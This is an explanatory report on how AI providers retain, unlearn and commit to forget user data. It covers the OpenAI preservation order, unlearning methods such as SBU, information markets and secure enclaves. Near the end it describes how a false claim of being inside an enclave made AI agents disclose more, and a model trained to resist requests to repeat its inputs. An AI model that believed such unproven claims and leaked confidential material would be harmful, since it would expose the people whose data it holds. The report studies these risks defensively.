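A legal duty to keep records can override users' deletions, as happened in a New York case, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted to examine what ChatGPT had produced. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that this included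 data users had asked OpenAI to delete and data covered by legal rights to erasure.

OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Two days later, Wang refused to reconsider, but she left OpenAI free to ask again. OpenAI first told users on 5 June that it was keeping their deleted chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He found it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports.

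If Ana had deleted her chat that June, it would have disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in separate storage. Living in the EU would not have helped her at first. An American court order does not create a duty under EU or member-state law, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims to justify keeping the chat. It is doubtful whether that exception covers the chats of millions of people who were not involved in the dispute.

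The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order also did not apply to business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because OpenAI does not store their prompts and answers. For someone in Ana's position, such an agreement protects better than a promise to delete data within 30 days, since a court can extend the 30 days but can't order a company to preserve text it never stored.

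OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. The agreement also ended the requirement to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and it required further preservation only for selected accounts. OpenAI continued to hold some data dating from April to September 2025 for users elsewhere, but only a small legal and security team could access it.

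On 5 January 2026, Stein also upheld an order that OpenAI give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats, including those unrelated to their articles. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that Stein considered users' privacy interests sincere but adequately protected by the limited sample, the removal of identifying information and a court order restricting the use of evidence. Even without names and addresses, a chat that describes a rare illness, a hospital and the dates of a patient's leave might still identify her.

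OpenAI has since faced the opposite charge. In July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools that could search them (Moreno, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). In early November, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle some or all of the claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

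## Removing knowledge from weights as well as memory: Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

If a developer has trained a model on Ana's conversations, deleting the stored copies does not remove her diagnosis from the model. Removing it requires unlearning, which a persistent memory makes harder because information can pass from the memory into the weights and back.

### How a conversation gets into the weights

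A provider may train its next model on chats from users who have allowed it. Some researchers also want agents to learn from their work as they go, so that they don't have to look up notes each time. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, present a method for this. Applied to the hospital's letter, it would work as follows:

1. The model reads the letter, writes questions that someone might later ask about it, and answers them with the letter in its context.
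2. A copy of the model receives the same questions without the letter. Training adjusts a small set of new weights until the copy's probabilities and internal states resemble those of the model that has the letter.
3. The software merges the new weights into the old ones.

The researchers measure how much of the letter's benefit remains once it is gone:

consolidation rate = (*P*<sub>after</sub> − *P*<sub>before</sub>) / (*P*<sub>context</sub> − *P*<sub>before</sub>),

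where *P* is the model's performance before training, with the text in its context, and after training without the text. With invented numbers, a model that answers 20% of questions about the letter without it, 80% with it and 73% after training has a rate of about 88%. In a test with 50 factual edits in a row on a model with 14 billion parameters, the rate was 88.9%, and the model kept 99.8% of its performance on other questions.

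Like REMORY, Cortex trains a model to behave as if a text were still in its context. A harness can discard REMORY's soft tokens, but it cannot remove one letter from merged weights. Cortex also keeps the generated questions for later rounds of training, although it doesn't store the original texts. A question such as "On which Mondays does Ana have chemotherapy?" would be another derived copy.

### The unlearning objective

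The surest way to remove Ana's data is to train the model again without it, which produces an unexposed model. Doing this for every request would cost far too much, so most methods give the existing model some extra training instead. The developer collects the data to remove in a forget set and the data to keep in a retain set. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, write the usual objective as

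*L*(*w*) = −λ<sub>f</sub> *L*<sub>f</sub>(*S*<sub>f</sub>, *w*) + λ<sub>r</sub> *L*<sub>r</sub>(*S*<sub>r</sub>, *w*).

Here *w* is the model's weights, *S*<sub>f</sub> is the forget set and *S*<sub>r</sub> is the retain set. The losses *L*<sub>f</sub> and *L*<sub>r</sub> measure how badly the model predicts each set, and the two λs control the balance between them. Training lowers the total. Because of the minus sign, this raises the loss on the forget set, while the other term keeps the loss on the retain set low.

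The usual loss for a word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives "lymphoma" a probability of 0.9 after "Ana has", the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.001, it is 6.9. Gradient ascent keeps raising this loss. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent can keep changing the weights long after the word has become unlikely, which can damage unrelated abilities.

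Researchers have proposed gentler methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to disfavour the answers in the forget set, RMU disturbs the model's internal states when it processes that set, and UNDIAL trains the model towards altered answers. All three need the forget set, so a developer who wants to remove Ana's data has to keep some of it until training ends.

### Backflow between memory and weights

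Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) that changing the weights is not enough to make an agent with persistent memory forget something. Suppose the developer removes Ana's diagnosis from the weights but the note "Ana has lymphoma" stays in memory. The harness retrieves the note for a related request, the model mentions the diagnosis in a new summary, and later training on that conversation puts it back in the weights.

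Conversely, if the harness deletes the note but the model still associates Ana with lymphoma, the model may mention lymphoma when she asks about sick leave, and the memory software may save that as a new note. Wang and colleagues call both kinds of return "backflow".

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) also reports a return from memory, where persistent memory let agents regain access to knowledge that three unlearning methods had removed from the weights. Ana's illness can return from the weights only if the model knows enough about her to bring it up unprompted. That seems more likely for a model that keeps learning from one user, as Cortex would allow, than for one trained on millions of people's chats.

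Wang and colleagues' Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU) cleans the memory before changing the weights. This order keeps retrieved notes from reintroducing the diagnosis during the training meant to remove it.

### Deleting a memory and what came from it

SBU stores the memory as a graph. Each conversation, summary, general conclusion or fact is a node, and a link records that one node came from another. Each node also has a counter that tracks dependencies, so the software can distinguish a summary based only on Ana's claim from one with other sources. When Ana asks the agent to forget a conversation, the software takes four steps:

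1. It adds the conversation to a blocklist, and any search that consults the list skips it.
2. It follows the links to everything derived from the conversation. It removes items with no other source, lowers the counters of shared items and marks the model's general conclusions as outdated.
3. It deletes the conversation and its vector. Once the blocklist has more than 100 entries, it also rebuilds the search index.
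4. It records the deletion in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

Sparing shared items protects useful information, but it can also preserve the secret. Suppose a summary draws on Ana's claim and on a chat about holidays, and reads, "Ana prefers aisle seats and is at the hospital every third Monday." The holiday chat still supports the summary, so it stays, along with the detail about the hospital. Wang and colleagues' deletion formula contradicts this description, because it removes everything derived from the conversation, so it would delete the seat preference too. Writing a new summary from the holiday chat alone would avoid both problems.

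The method also depends on complete links. If the software saves a note without recording where it came from, a deletion will miss it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tracking may not capture information that passes between agents through a shared store.

### Training the model to be uncertain

For the weights, SBU avoids raising the loss without limit. It gives the model a definite target, the output of a second model whose weights are random:

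*L*(θ) = CE<sub>retain</sub> + λ<sub>F</sub> *T*<sup>2</sup> KL<sub>forget</sub>(*p*<sub>θ</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>0</sub>).

CE<sub>retain</sub> is the ordinary loss on the retain set. KL<sub>forget</sub> is the divergence between the model's probabilities, *p*<sub>θ</sub>, and those of the random model, *p*<sub>0</sub>, on questions from the forget set. The temperature *T* flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, and λ<sub>F</sub> sets the strength of forgetting.

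A random model has not learned to favour "lymphoma" over "asthma", so training another model towards it should make that model uncertain. Wang and colleagues contrast this with gradient ascent, which tends to produce wrong answers and damage knowledge the model should keep. Uncertainty also reveals less than conspicuously avoiding "lymphoma" would.

But the random model differs from one that never saw Ana's data. If asked about her illness, the latter would say in normal sentences that it didn't know. A model pushed too close to random output might produce nonsense, which would show that someone had removed something. The strength of the forgetting, λ<sub>F</sub>, therefore matters. With λ<sub>F</sub> below 0.5, the model still answered 86% of the forget questions correctly. At 3 or more, its accuracy on unseen questions dropped to 66%. The researchers chose 1.5.

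### What the tests of SBU measured

Wang and colleagues tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The data came from three collections of medical questions, mostly from examinations, with no real patients. They removed 100 or 1,000 questions at a time. These are the results on MedQA, a collection from professional examinations, with 100 questions to forget:

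| Method | Correct on forget questions | Correct on unseen questions | Attacker's score (0.5 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.0% | 87.0% | 0.618 |
| NPO | 90.0% | 87.7% | 0.637 |
| SBU | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

The last column comes from a membership inference attack, in which someone tries to tell from the model's losses whether a question was in its training data. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training question above a randomly chosen new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues report a privacy improvement of 24.8%, but that figure uses a rescaled version of this score and compares SBU with a different method, sequential fine-tuning.

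The model still answered 73% of the "forgotten" questions correctly, but this doesn't show that SBU failed. The original model did about as well on questions it had never seen as on these, so most of its correct answers probably came from general medical knowledge. A model never trained on the forget questions might score around 90% on them, and by that standard 73% is too low. Ana's diagnosis is different because general medical knowledge can't reveal it, so this test can't establish how completely SBU would remove it.

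Changing the weights accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on the forget questions. Accuracy was 74.3% with the weight changes alone, nearly the same as with both parts, and 85.7% with the memory deletion alone. The two parts together did better against the attacker, with a score of 0.552, compared with 0.583 for the weight changes alone and 0.621 for the memory deletion alone.

In a simulated session, deleting an entry reduced its retrieval rate from 100% to zero. Memory accuracy on the forget questions fell from 78% to 14% on MedQA, but only from 84% to 30% on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The researchers present a case study of backflow, the problem SBU is meant to solve, but don't measure how often an agent writes deleted information back.

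SBU's advantage over other methods was also uneven. With 1,000 questions to forget on MedMCQA, its attacker score was a perfect 0.500, but every other method scored between 0.508 and 0.509. A separate comparison of memory strategies, labeled as using 100 questions to forget, has the same SBU results as this test with 1,000. At least one of the labels must be wrong, so the results need an independent check.

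### Secure Forgetting: comparison with an unexposed agent

Most companies that build agents rent a model and can't change its weights. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work within this limit by deleting the relevant entries from the agent's memory and adding a prompt that steers the agent away from what it should forget. A small, separately trained model writes this prompt from the user's request.

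What sets their work apart is the definition of success, which is the unexposed-agent standard with a small tolerance:

*d*(π(*a* | *s*; *x*′) ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>(*a* | *s*)) ≤ ε.

Here π(*a* | *s*; *x*′) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* with the altered prompt *x*′, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability for the unexposed agent. The divergence *d* between them may be at most ε.

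The researchers tested Synchronized Backflow Unlearning in GridWorld, a simple maze in which the agent collects treasure. Before forgetting, agents passed through a chosen cell in 97% to 99% of runs. Afterwards they did so in 1% to 2%, the same range as for agents that had never seen the cell. The researchers also tried to reconstruct a forgotten maze from the agents' movements. They recovered 12% to 18% of it, compared with 13% to 16% from agents that had never seen the maze.

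These matches are much better than an ordinary accuracy score could show, but the task is easy. The agent only has to stay out of a cell, whereas Ana's assistant has to write a whole letter without including a revealing detail. The prompt can also contain the secret. In a household simulation, one generated prompt names the cabinet that the agent is supposed to forget. A similar prompt for Ana would contain her diagnosis, just as "forget that I have lymphoma" does.

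### Looking up what the model has forgotten

An agent with tools may not need its weights or its memory to recover a fact. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) calls this problem agentic tool unlearning. In its tests, NPO lowered models' scores on the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the same models could use tools, the two reported scores rose to 29.8 and 68.6, close to those of agents whose models had not undergone unlearning. Despite the similar name, *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* is about removing a model's skill in using a particular tool.

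Tools don't always have this effect. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, adding web search lowered scores on both the forget set and the retain set in all six combinations of model and method. The effect may depend on what the tool can find and how well the model uses it. Unlearning would do little for Ana unless the harness also blocked access to the hospital's letter in her mailbox.

### When Ana supplies the fact again

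Ana may still want the assistant to use her diagnosis when she provides it. If the insurer writes back to ask about her treatment, the assistant has to read the hospital's letter and answer. Peng and colleagues found that unlearning can damage a model's ability to use information in the prompt. They trained models on the biographies of invented authors, removed 5% of the material, and then asked about the removed facts with the correct answer in the prompt.

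Six unlearning methods reduced the small model Gemma-2B-IT's performance on this task by 15.5% to 100%. After RMU, the model responded with strings of repeated syllables, even though the answer was in its context. Peng and colleagues think the penalty on the forget set spreads through the model's internal representations and suppresses the facts wherever they appear.

Their remedy adds a third term to the objective:

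λ<sub>c</sub> KL(*p*<sub>w</sub>(· | *q*, *c*) ‖ *p*<sub>orig</sub>(· | *q*, *c*)),

where *q* is a question and *c* a text that contains the answer. The term keeps the model's answers close to the original model's when the text is present. Another language model judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with these results for Gemma-2B-IT:

| Method | Fact supplied, ordinary objective | Fact supplied, added term | Fact not supplied, ordinary objective | Fact not supplied, added term |
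|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| UNDIAL | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Scores should be high when the prompt supplies the fact and low when it doesn't. With the fact supplied, the added term raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.98. It barely weakened the forgetting, except for a small loss with NPO. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Performance fell when the text was long or contained contradictory information.

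This goal conflicts with agentic tool unlearning, which treats it as a failure if the model can use a removed fact once a tool has found it. Ana needs the model to use the diagnosis when writing to the insurer but not when writing to Ms Keller, and neither objective takes the recipient into account. A model with the added term would use the diagnosis normally in any letter, so the harness would still have to keep it out of the context for the letter to Ms Keller.

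### The order of past training

Even a careful unlearning method may be unable to reproduce a model that was never trained on the forgotten data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove that the outcome of local methods, which use only the forget set, can depend on the order in which the model learned its data.

Their proof concerns simple linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. The two models end up with slightly different weights. In gradient ascent on a squared loss, each step pushes a prediction away from the right answer in proportion to its current error. If two models have errors of 1.0 and 1.1 and each step multiplies the errors by 1.1, the gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 11.7 after 50 steps. In the general result, the average squared distance between the models' predictions eventually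 grows at least as fast as

*c* (1 + ρ)<sup>2*t*</sup>,

where *t* is the number of steps and *c* and ρ are positive constants. Two models that far apart can't both match the same retrained model. Giving each its own retrained counterpart would not help for long, because the distance between the counterparts is fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing.

In practice, a developer would stop long before the predictions became absurd, so Yu and colleagues also ran short tests on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on four datasets in sequence, varying only the position of a safety dataset, and then unlearned that dataset. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

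The models were also slower to forget what they had learned last. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unlearned responses by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. This could make Ana's data harder to remove if she asked a provider soon after it had trained on it. The theorem doesn't cover SBU or the method of Peng and colleagues, because they use retained data, but their results may still depend on training order.

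### Traces in the probabilities

A model can stop stating a fact and still give it an unusually high probability. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small Qwen model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They then measured how much of the original learning remained in the log-probability ℓ of a sentence stating each fact:

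remaining share = (ℓ<sub>now</sub> − ℓ<sub>original</sub>) / (ℓ<sub>learned</sub> − ℓ<sub>original</sub>).

The value is 0 if the sentence is as unlikely as it was before the model learned the fact, and 1 if it is as likely as it was right after. The original model serves as the unexposed model.

When the training repeated a single statement of each fact, the final model answered every question about an earlier fact incorrectly in 54 cases across three training runs. In these cases, the median share of the learned increase in log-probability that remained was 69%. In a hypothetical example, if learning had raised a sentence's log-probability from −20 to −10, a remaining share of 69% would put it at −13.1, making the sentence about 1,000 times as likely as in the original model.

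The model lost the ability to state these facts as it learned new ones, not through deliberate unlearning, which might leave a smaller trace. Of its wrong answers, 68.8% contained material from a later fact. O'Neill and colleagues also did not show that anyone could recover the facts from the probabilities. They cite other work on editing single facts in a model, where masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits.

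The attack used to test SBU looks for traces of this kind because it measures loss, which is a negative log-probability. SBU's score of 0.552 suggests that few traces remained on average, but a strong trace of one fact could go unnoticed in an average over 100 exam questions. The company that runs the model could check for Ana's diagnosis by comparing the probabilities of "Ana has lymphoma" and "Ana has asthma" in the unlearned model and in one that was never trained on her data. Ms Keller couldn't make that comparison from a letter.

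## Committing to forget: the Information Bazaar and secure hardware

When a company tells Ana that it has deleted her chat or removed her data from a model, she has to trust the company. If she could be sure in advance that a reader would forget her medical file, she could show it to people she would otherwise refuse. Researchers have studied this use of forgetting mainly in markets for information, where buyers' inability to forget causes a well-known problem.

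### Arrow's information paradox

A buyer can judge the value of information only by reading it, and after reading it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962. Sellers who expect buyers to read without paying reveal little, so buyers offer only what average information is worth, and sellers with better information leave the market.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the paradox with John Harrison, the English clockmaker who built a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude. After he revealed the clock to claim a public reward, officials kept changing the conditions, and he waited forty years for his money. Patents and non-disclosure agreements offer some protection, but the inventor has to notice any misuse and prove it in court.

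Ana could face the same problem. Suppose Ms Keller's company won't approve nine weeks of leave without evidence that it is medically necessary. The hospital's letter would be enough, but Ms Keller couldn't forget the diagnosis after reading it.

### The Information Bazaar

A language model retains nothing between calls, so software can let it read something and then discard the text. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, around this ability:

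1. A user gives a buying agent a question and a budget, and the agent posts a request on a bulletin board.
2. Selling agents search their documents and reply with offers. Each offer contains a price and the full text of a passage.
3. Software narrows the offers down to three, and a language model reads these and decides which to buy.
4. The software erases the rejected passages. The agent keeps the ones it bought, may ask follow-up questions, and writes its answer from purchased passages only.

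The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models, priced according to how often other papers had cited the first author. The researchers used 110 questions, each generated from a passage that answered it (the "gold passage").

In one experiment, the models chose among the gold passage and two alternatives, either after reading them or from their titles alone. When the models could read the passages first, GPT-4 bought the gold passage alone 17% more often, Llama 2 18% more often and GPT-3.5 5% more often. Much of Llama 2's improvement came from no longer buying other passages along with the gold one. Reading before buying also led to better answers for the same money, especially at higher spending. Without it, answers stopped improving once the agent had spent about 50 credits.

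GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 judgements it agreed with two human reviewers about as often as they agreed with each other. All these models date from 2022 or 2023, and some made poor purchases. GPT-3.5 often bought two rewordings of the same passage unless its prompt made it argue both sides first. Newer models would probably choose better, but a model's skill at choosing doesn't affect whether it forgets.

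The simulator makes buying agents in the Bazaar forget through ordinary context clearing. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the marketplace acts as a regulator and controls these agents. A real seller would have to trust whoever ran the market, because a buyer who ran the agent on their own computer could save every passage before rejecting it. The experiments measured purchases and answers, so they show the value of inspection if buyers forget, but do not show that a buyer can be made to forget.

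A buyer can also inspect a claim and still lack context that would change its value. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer assigns an event a probability of 10%. A claim raises this to 40%, but further context would lower it to 20%. Under the paper's formula, for a buyer whose forecasts earn a logarithmic score, the claim is worth 0.31 alone and 0.04 with its context. A seller who has both therefore earns more by leaving out the context.

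Their remedy is to let the agent also buy information about the offers, such as a fact-check. But an agent that forgets each fact-check after using it can make mistakes. Suppose an agent choosing dinner learns that raw legumes are toxic. While deciding what information to buy, it also learns that boiling removes the toxin. If it forgets this before choosing dinner, it picks rice, although boiled legumes would be healthier. In the improved version, the agent keeps everything it has paid for until the final decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for this kind of market.

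### Conditional Recall: a seller who gains by forgetting

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, examine what changes when an agent can forget and others can see that it has. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. Game theory describes a player's knowledge by information sets, which group together the situations the player can't tell apart. It usually assumes perfect recall. If *E*<sub>i</sub>(*h*) is everything player *i* has observed and done in the course of events *h*, then

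*E*<sub>i</sub>(*h*) = *E*<sub>i</sub>(*h*′) whenever *h* and *h*′ are in the same information set.

The pill merges sets that would stay separate if the player remembered. After reading the hospital's letter, Ms Keller can tell whether she is in the "lymphoma" or the "broken leg" situation, but after taking the pill she no longer can. The player remembers taking the pill but can't recover what it erased. The other players see the player take it, which matters because they will change their behaviour only if they know that the player has forgotten.

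The pill would solve Arrow's paradox. The buyer pays a third party in advance and reads the information. If the buyer is satisfied, they keep the information and the seller gets the money. Otherwise, the buyer takes the pill and gets a refund.

Forgetting can also be profitable in ordinary trade. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a pharmacist sees the same customer on two days. The customer wants at most one unit a day, can't store it, and values it at *v* on both days. The pharmacist knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

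Suppose first that the pharmacist remembers. The prices follow by working backwards:

1. Suppose only customers with *v* of at least *c* buy today. After a sale, the pharmacist knows that *v* is between *c* and 1, and the most profitable price tomorrow is *c*, provided *c* is at least 0.5. After a refusal, *v* is between 0 and *c*, and the best price is *c*/2.
2. A customer with *v* = *c* who buys today at price *p* gains *c* − *p*, and nothing tomorrow. By waiting, she gains *c* − *c*/2 tomorrow. The two are equal when *c* = 2*p*.
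3. The pharmacist earns *p*(1 − *c*) today. Tomorrow brings *c*(1 − *c*) from customers who bought today and (*c*/2)<sup>2</sup> from those who waited. With *c* = 2*p*, the total is 3*p* − 5*p*<sup>2</sup>, which is highest at *p* = 0.3. Then *c* is 0.6.

The 40% of customers with values above 0.6 pay 0.3 today and 0.6 tomorrow. The 30% with values between 0.3 and 0.6 pay 0.3 tomorrow. Average earnings are

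0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

(The sum printed in *Conditional Recall* swaps the two shares and would give 0.39, but the total it states, 0.45, is correct.)

Now suppose the pharmacist forgets the customer overnight. Buying today can't raise tomorrow's price, so customers buy whenever *v* is at least *p*. The pharmacist earns 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.50 at *p* = 0.5.

A customer with a value of 0.55 shows why behaviour differs. If the pharmacist remembers, buying today at 0.3 gains her 0.25 but raises tomorrow's price to 0.6, which is more than her value. Waiting gains her the same 0.25 tomorrow, so she has no reason to buy today, and in equilibrium she waits. If the pharmacist forgets, buying today doesn't affect tomorrow's price, so she buys on both days at 0.5.

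Memory hurts the pharmacist only because customers anticipate its use. If they bought whenever today's price was below their value, a pharmacist with a memory could charge about 0.57 today and earn about 0.57 in total.

The forgetting leaves customers worse off. The customer with a value of 0.55 now gains 0.10 instead of 0.25, and the average gain across all customers falls from 0.325 to 0.25. A commitment to forget can therefore benefit the party that makes it at the expense of the people whose information is forgotten.

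A promise to forget would not be credible on its own. If customers believed it, a pharmacist who secretly kept records could raise earnings to about 0.56 by offering tomorrow's unit at 0.25 to anyone who had refused to pay 0.5 today. Customers therefore need evidence that the records are gone.

### How a secure enclave could read the hospital's letter

Schlegel and Sun suggest secure enclaves as a practical version of the pill. An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment that encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operating system and owner can't read its data. Outsiders can also verify which program the enclave is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make processors with these features.

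An enclave could check Ana's leave without showing Ms Keller the hospital's letter:

1. Prove the code. Ana's software sends the enclave a fresh random number, called a nonce. The hardware computes a hash of the loaded program, which serves as its fingerprint, and signs both with a built-in secret key. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the proof as σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(Hash(code), nonce). Ana's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program she and her employer have agreed on. The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old proof. This step is called remote attestation.
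2. Receive encrypted data. Ana's software encrypts the letter with the enclave's public key. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing models on secret questions, has both sides do this, so that one submits an encrypted model and the other an encrypted test. The proof must also cover the public key, or the machine's owner could substitute another one and read the letter.
3. Compute. A model inside the enclave reads the letter and answers the agreed question, "Does this letter support nine weeks of absence?"
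4. Release a limited output. A filter lets only "yes" or "no" through.
5. Erase the keys and the state. The program deletes the letter, the model's working data and the private key. The machine's owner may have kept the encrypted letter, but can't read it without the key.

Attestation identifies the program, but somebody still has to read the code and check that it erases everything. Ana also has to trust the manufacturer, whose key makes the signature valid.

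### NDAI Agreements: disclosure that depends on a deal

Stephenson and colleagues use an enclave to solve the inventor's problem. In their model, an invention is worth ω with an investor's help, and an inventor working alone can realise only a share α<sub>0</sub> of that. Without protection, the investor can use any disclosed idea without paying for it, so the inventor discloses nothing and earns α<sub>0</sub>ω.

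With an enclave, both sides send agents into it. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the investor's agent, which has a fixed budget, makes an offer. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either walks away, it deletes the session. The agents split the gain from cooperation equally, so the inventor receives

ω(1 + α<sub>0</sub>)/2.

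Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor and 40 without. They split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. Both do better with a deal, so the inventor has reason to disclose everything. The agents can make mistakes, but the budget limits overpayment and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

Stephenson and colleagues also consider having inventors use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to prove single facts about an invention without showing it. They object that the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. For example, a buyer with proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds and needs little petrol may assume it is a forklift when it is actually an elephant.

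Since enclaves can fail, they suggest splitting the secret among several providers so that it takes *k* of them to reconstruct it. If *q* is the chance that someone catches the conspirators and *C* the penalty, stealing the secret doesn't pay as long as

(1 − *q*) ω/*k* ≤ *q* *C*.

They consider a case with five providers, three of which would have to collude to steal a secret. They assume a 4.4% chance of detection and a penalty of $7.5 billion, the estimated value of a provider's whole enclave business. A secret worth up to about $1 billion would be safe under these assumptions. The result depends heavily on their assumption that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. If each provider's breach were detected independently, the chance of detection would fall to about 1.5% and the limit to about $340 million. Ana's diagnosis is worth far less than that to a thief, but millions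 of medical files handled by one enclave service might not be.

### Trusted Capable Model Environments

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general arrangement, called a Trusted Capable Model Environment, in which a model acts as a trusted third party. The parties agree on a model, a prompt and the permitted inputs and outputs. For example, two people who want to know which of them is richer could each submit their wealth as a whole number and allow only the answers "first" and "second".

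The arrangement has to meet three conditions:

- The model is stateless, so it retains nothing from one use to the next.
- The system controls where information can flow, and users can verify the model, the prompt and the limits on inputs and outputs.
- The model is trustworthy and capable enough for the task.

Cryptography can already compare two people's wealth without revealing it, and with stronger guarantees. But it needs an exact mathematical description of the task, which is hard to give for a question about a doctor's letter. Language models can run under encryption, but reported methods take hundreds of seconds per token, according to Duddu and He.

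Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that current technology only partly meets their conditions. They tested the third condition by asking Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, whether the colours assigned to points in a network obeyed a simple rule. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. Models succeeded more often at writing a correct program to do the check. In Ana's case, a model could likewise extract the dates from the letter and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code.

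Hardware was a problem for the first condition. As of January 2025, they write, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee that data in their memory stayed confidential or that none remained after a computation, so operators had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again. For Ana, the last step of the protocol would then depend on the operator's procedures, which attestation of the program doesn't cover. Full attestation also requires publishing the code and the model, which in practice rules out most commercial models.

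### What people have built

Duddu and He report that Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services offer enclaves that can run large models. Schlegel and Sun cite a benchmark in which confidential mode slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by less than 7%. Committing to forget is harder than protecting data while a model processes it, because it also requires rules on what information may leave the enclave and a program that demonstrably erases the rest.

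Duddu and He have built a prototype that comes closer to such a commitment. They found that a model inside an enclave can still reveal its inputs in its answers, so they trained the model to resist requests to repeat its inputs and added a monitor that rewords answers containing sensitive information. They report negligible leakage in three applications and a loss of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks. The monitor would protect Ana only if it recognised "every third Monday" as sensitive.

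A commitment to forget is useful only if the agents involved act on it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes an earlier prototype in which language models played the negotiation game Diplomacy and could hold talks that would disappear if no pact resulted. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances than they did with ordinary talks, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

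Bottazzi and Park then tested whether models react sensibly to evidence about their surroundings. Ten models each played an inventor's agent answering an investor's agent, with 10 inventions, four situations and five runs of each. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer gave away:

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| There is no enclave | 0.303 |
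| There is an enclave | 0.445 |
| There is an enclave, and its proof is valid | 0.468 |
| There is an enclave, but its proof is invalid | 0.091 |

An invalid proof made every model more cautious. The effect of a valid proof varied widely, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.237 to 0.640 but lowering GPT-4o's by 71%. The experiment did not use a real enclave, and the researchers point out that nobody outside a working one could read the answers to score them.

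The second row is the most worrying for Ana, because a claim without proof raised disclosure by almost half. A dishonest employer could tell her assistant that it was in an enclave. The harness should therefore check the proof itself, and give the assistant the hospital's letter only if the proof is valid.

### How a secret can survive deletion

An enclave encrypts its memory, but outsiders can still observe side channels such as its timing, power use and memory access. If the program takes longer to process a long cancer file than a short note about a broken leg, the machine's owner can measure the difference. Schlegel and Sun cite several demonstrated attacks, including Foreshadow (2018), which extracted keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. Anyone with a stolen attestation key could sign a false proof for a program that saves everything.

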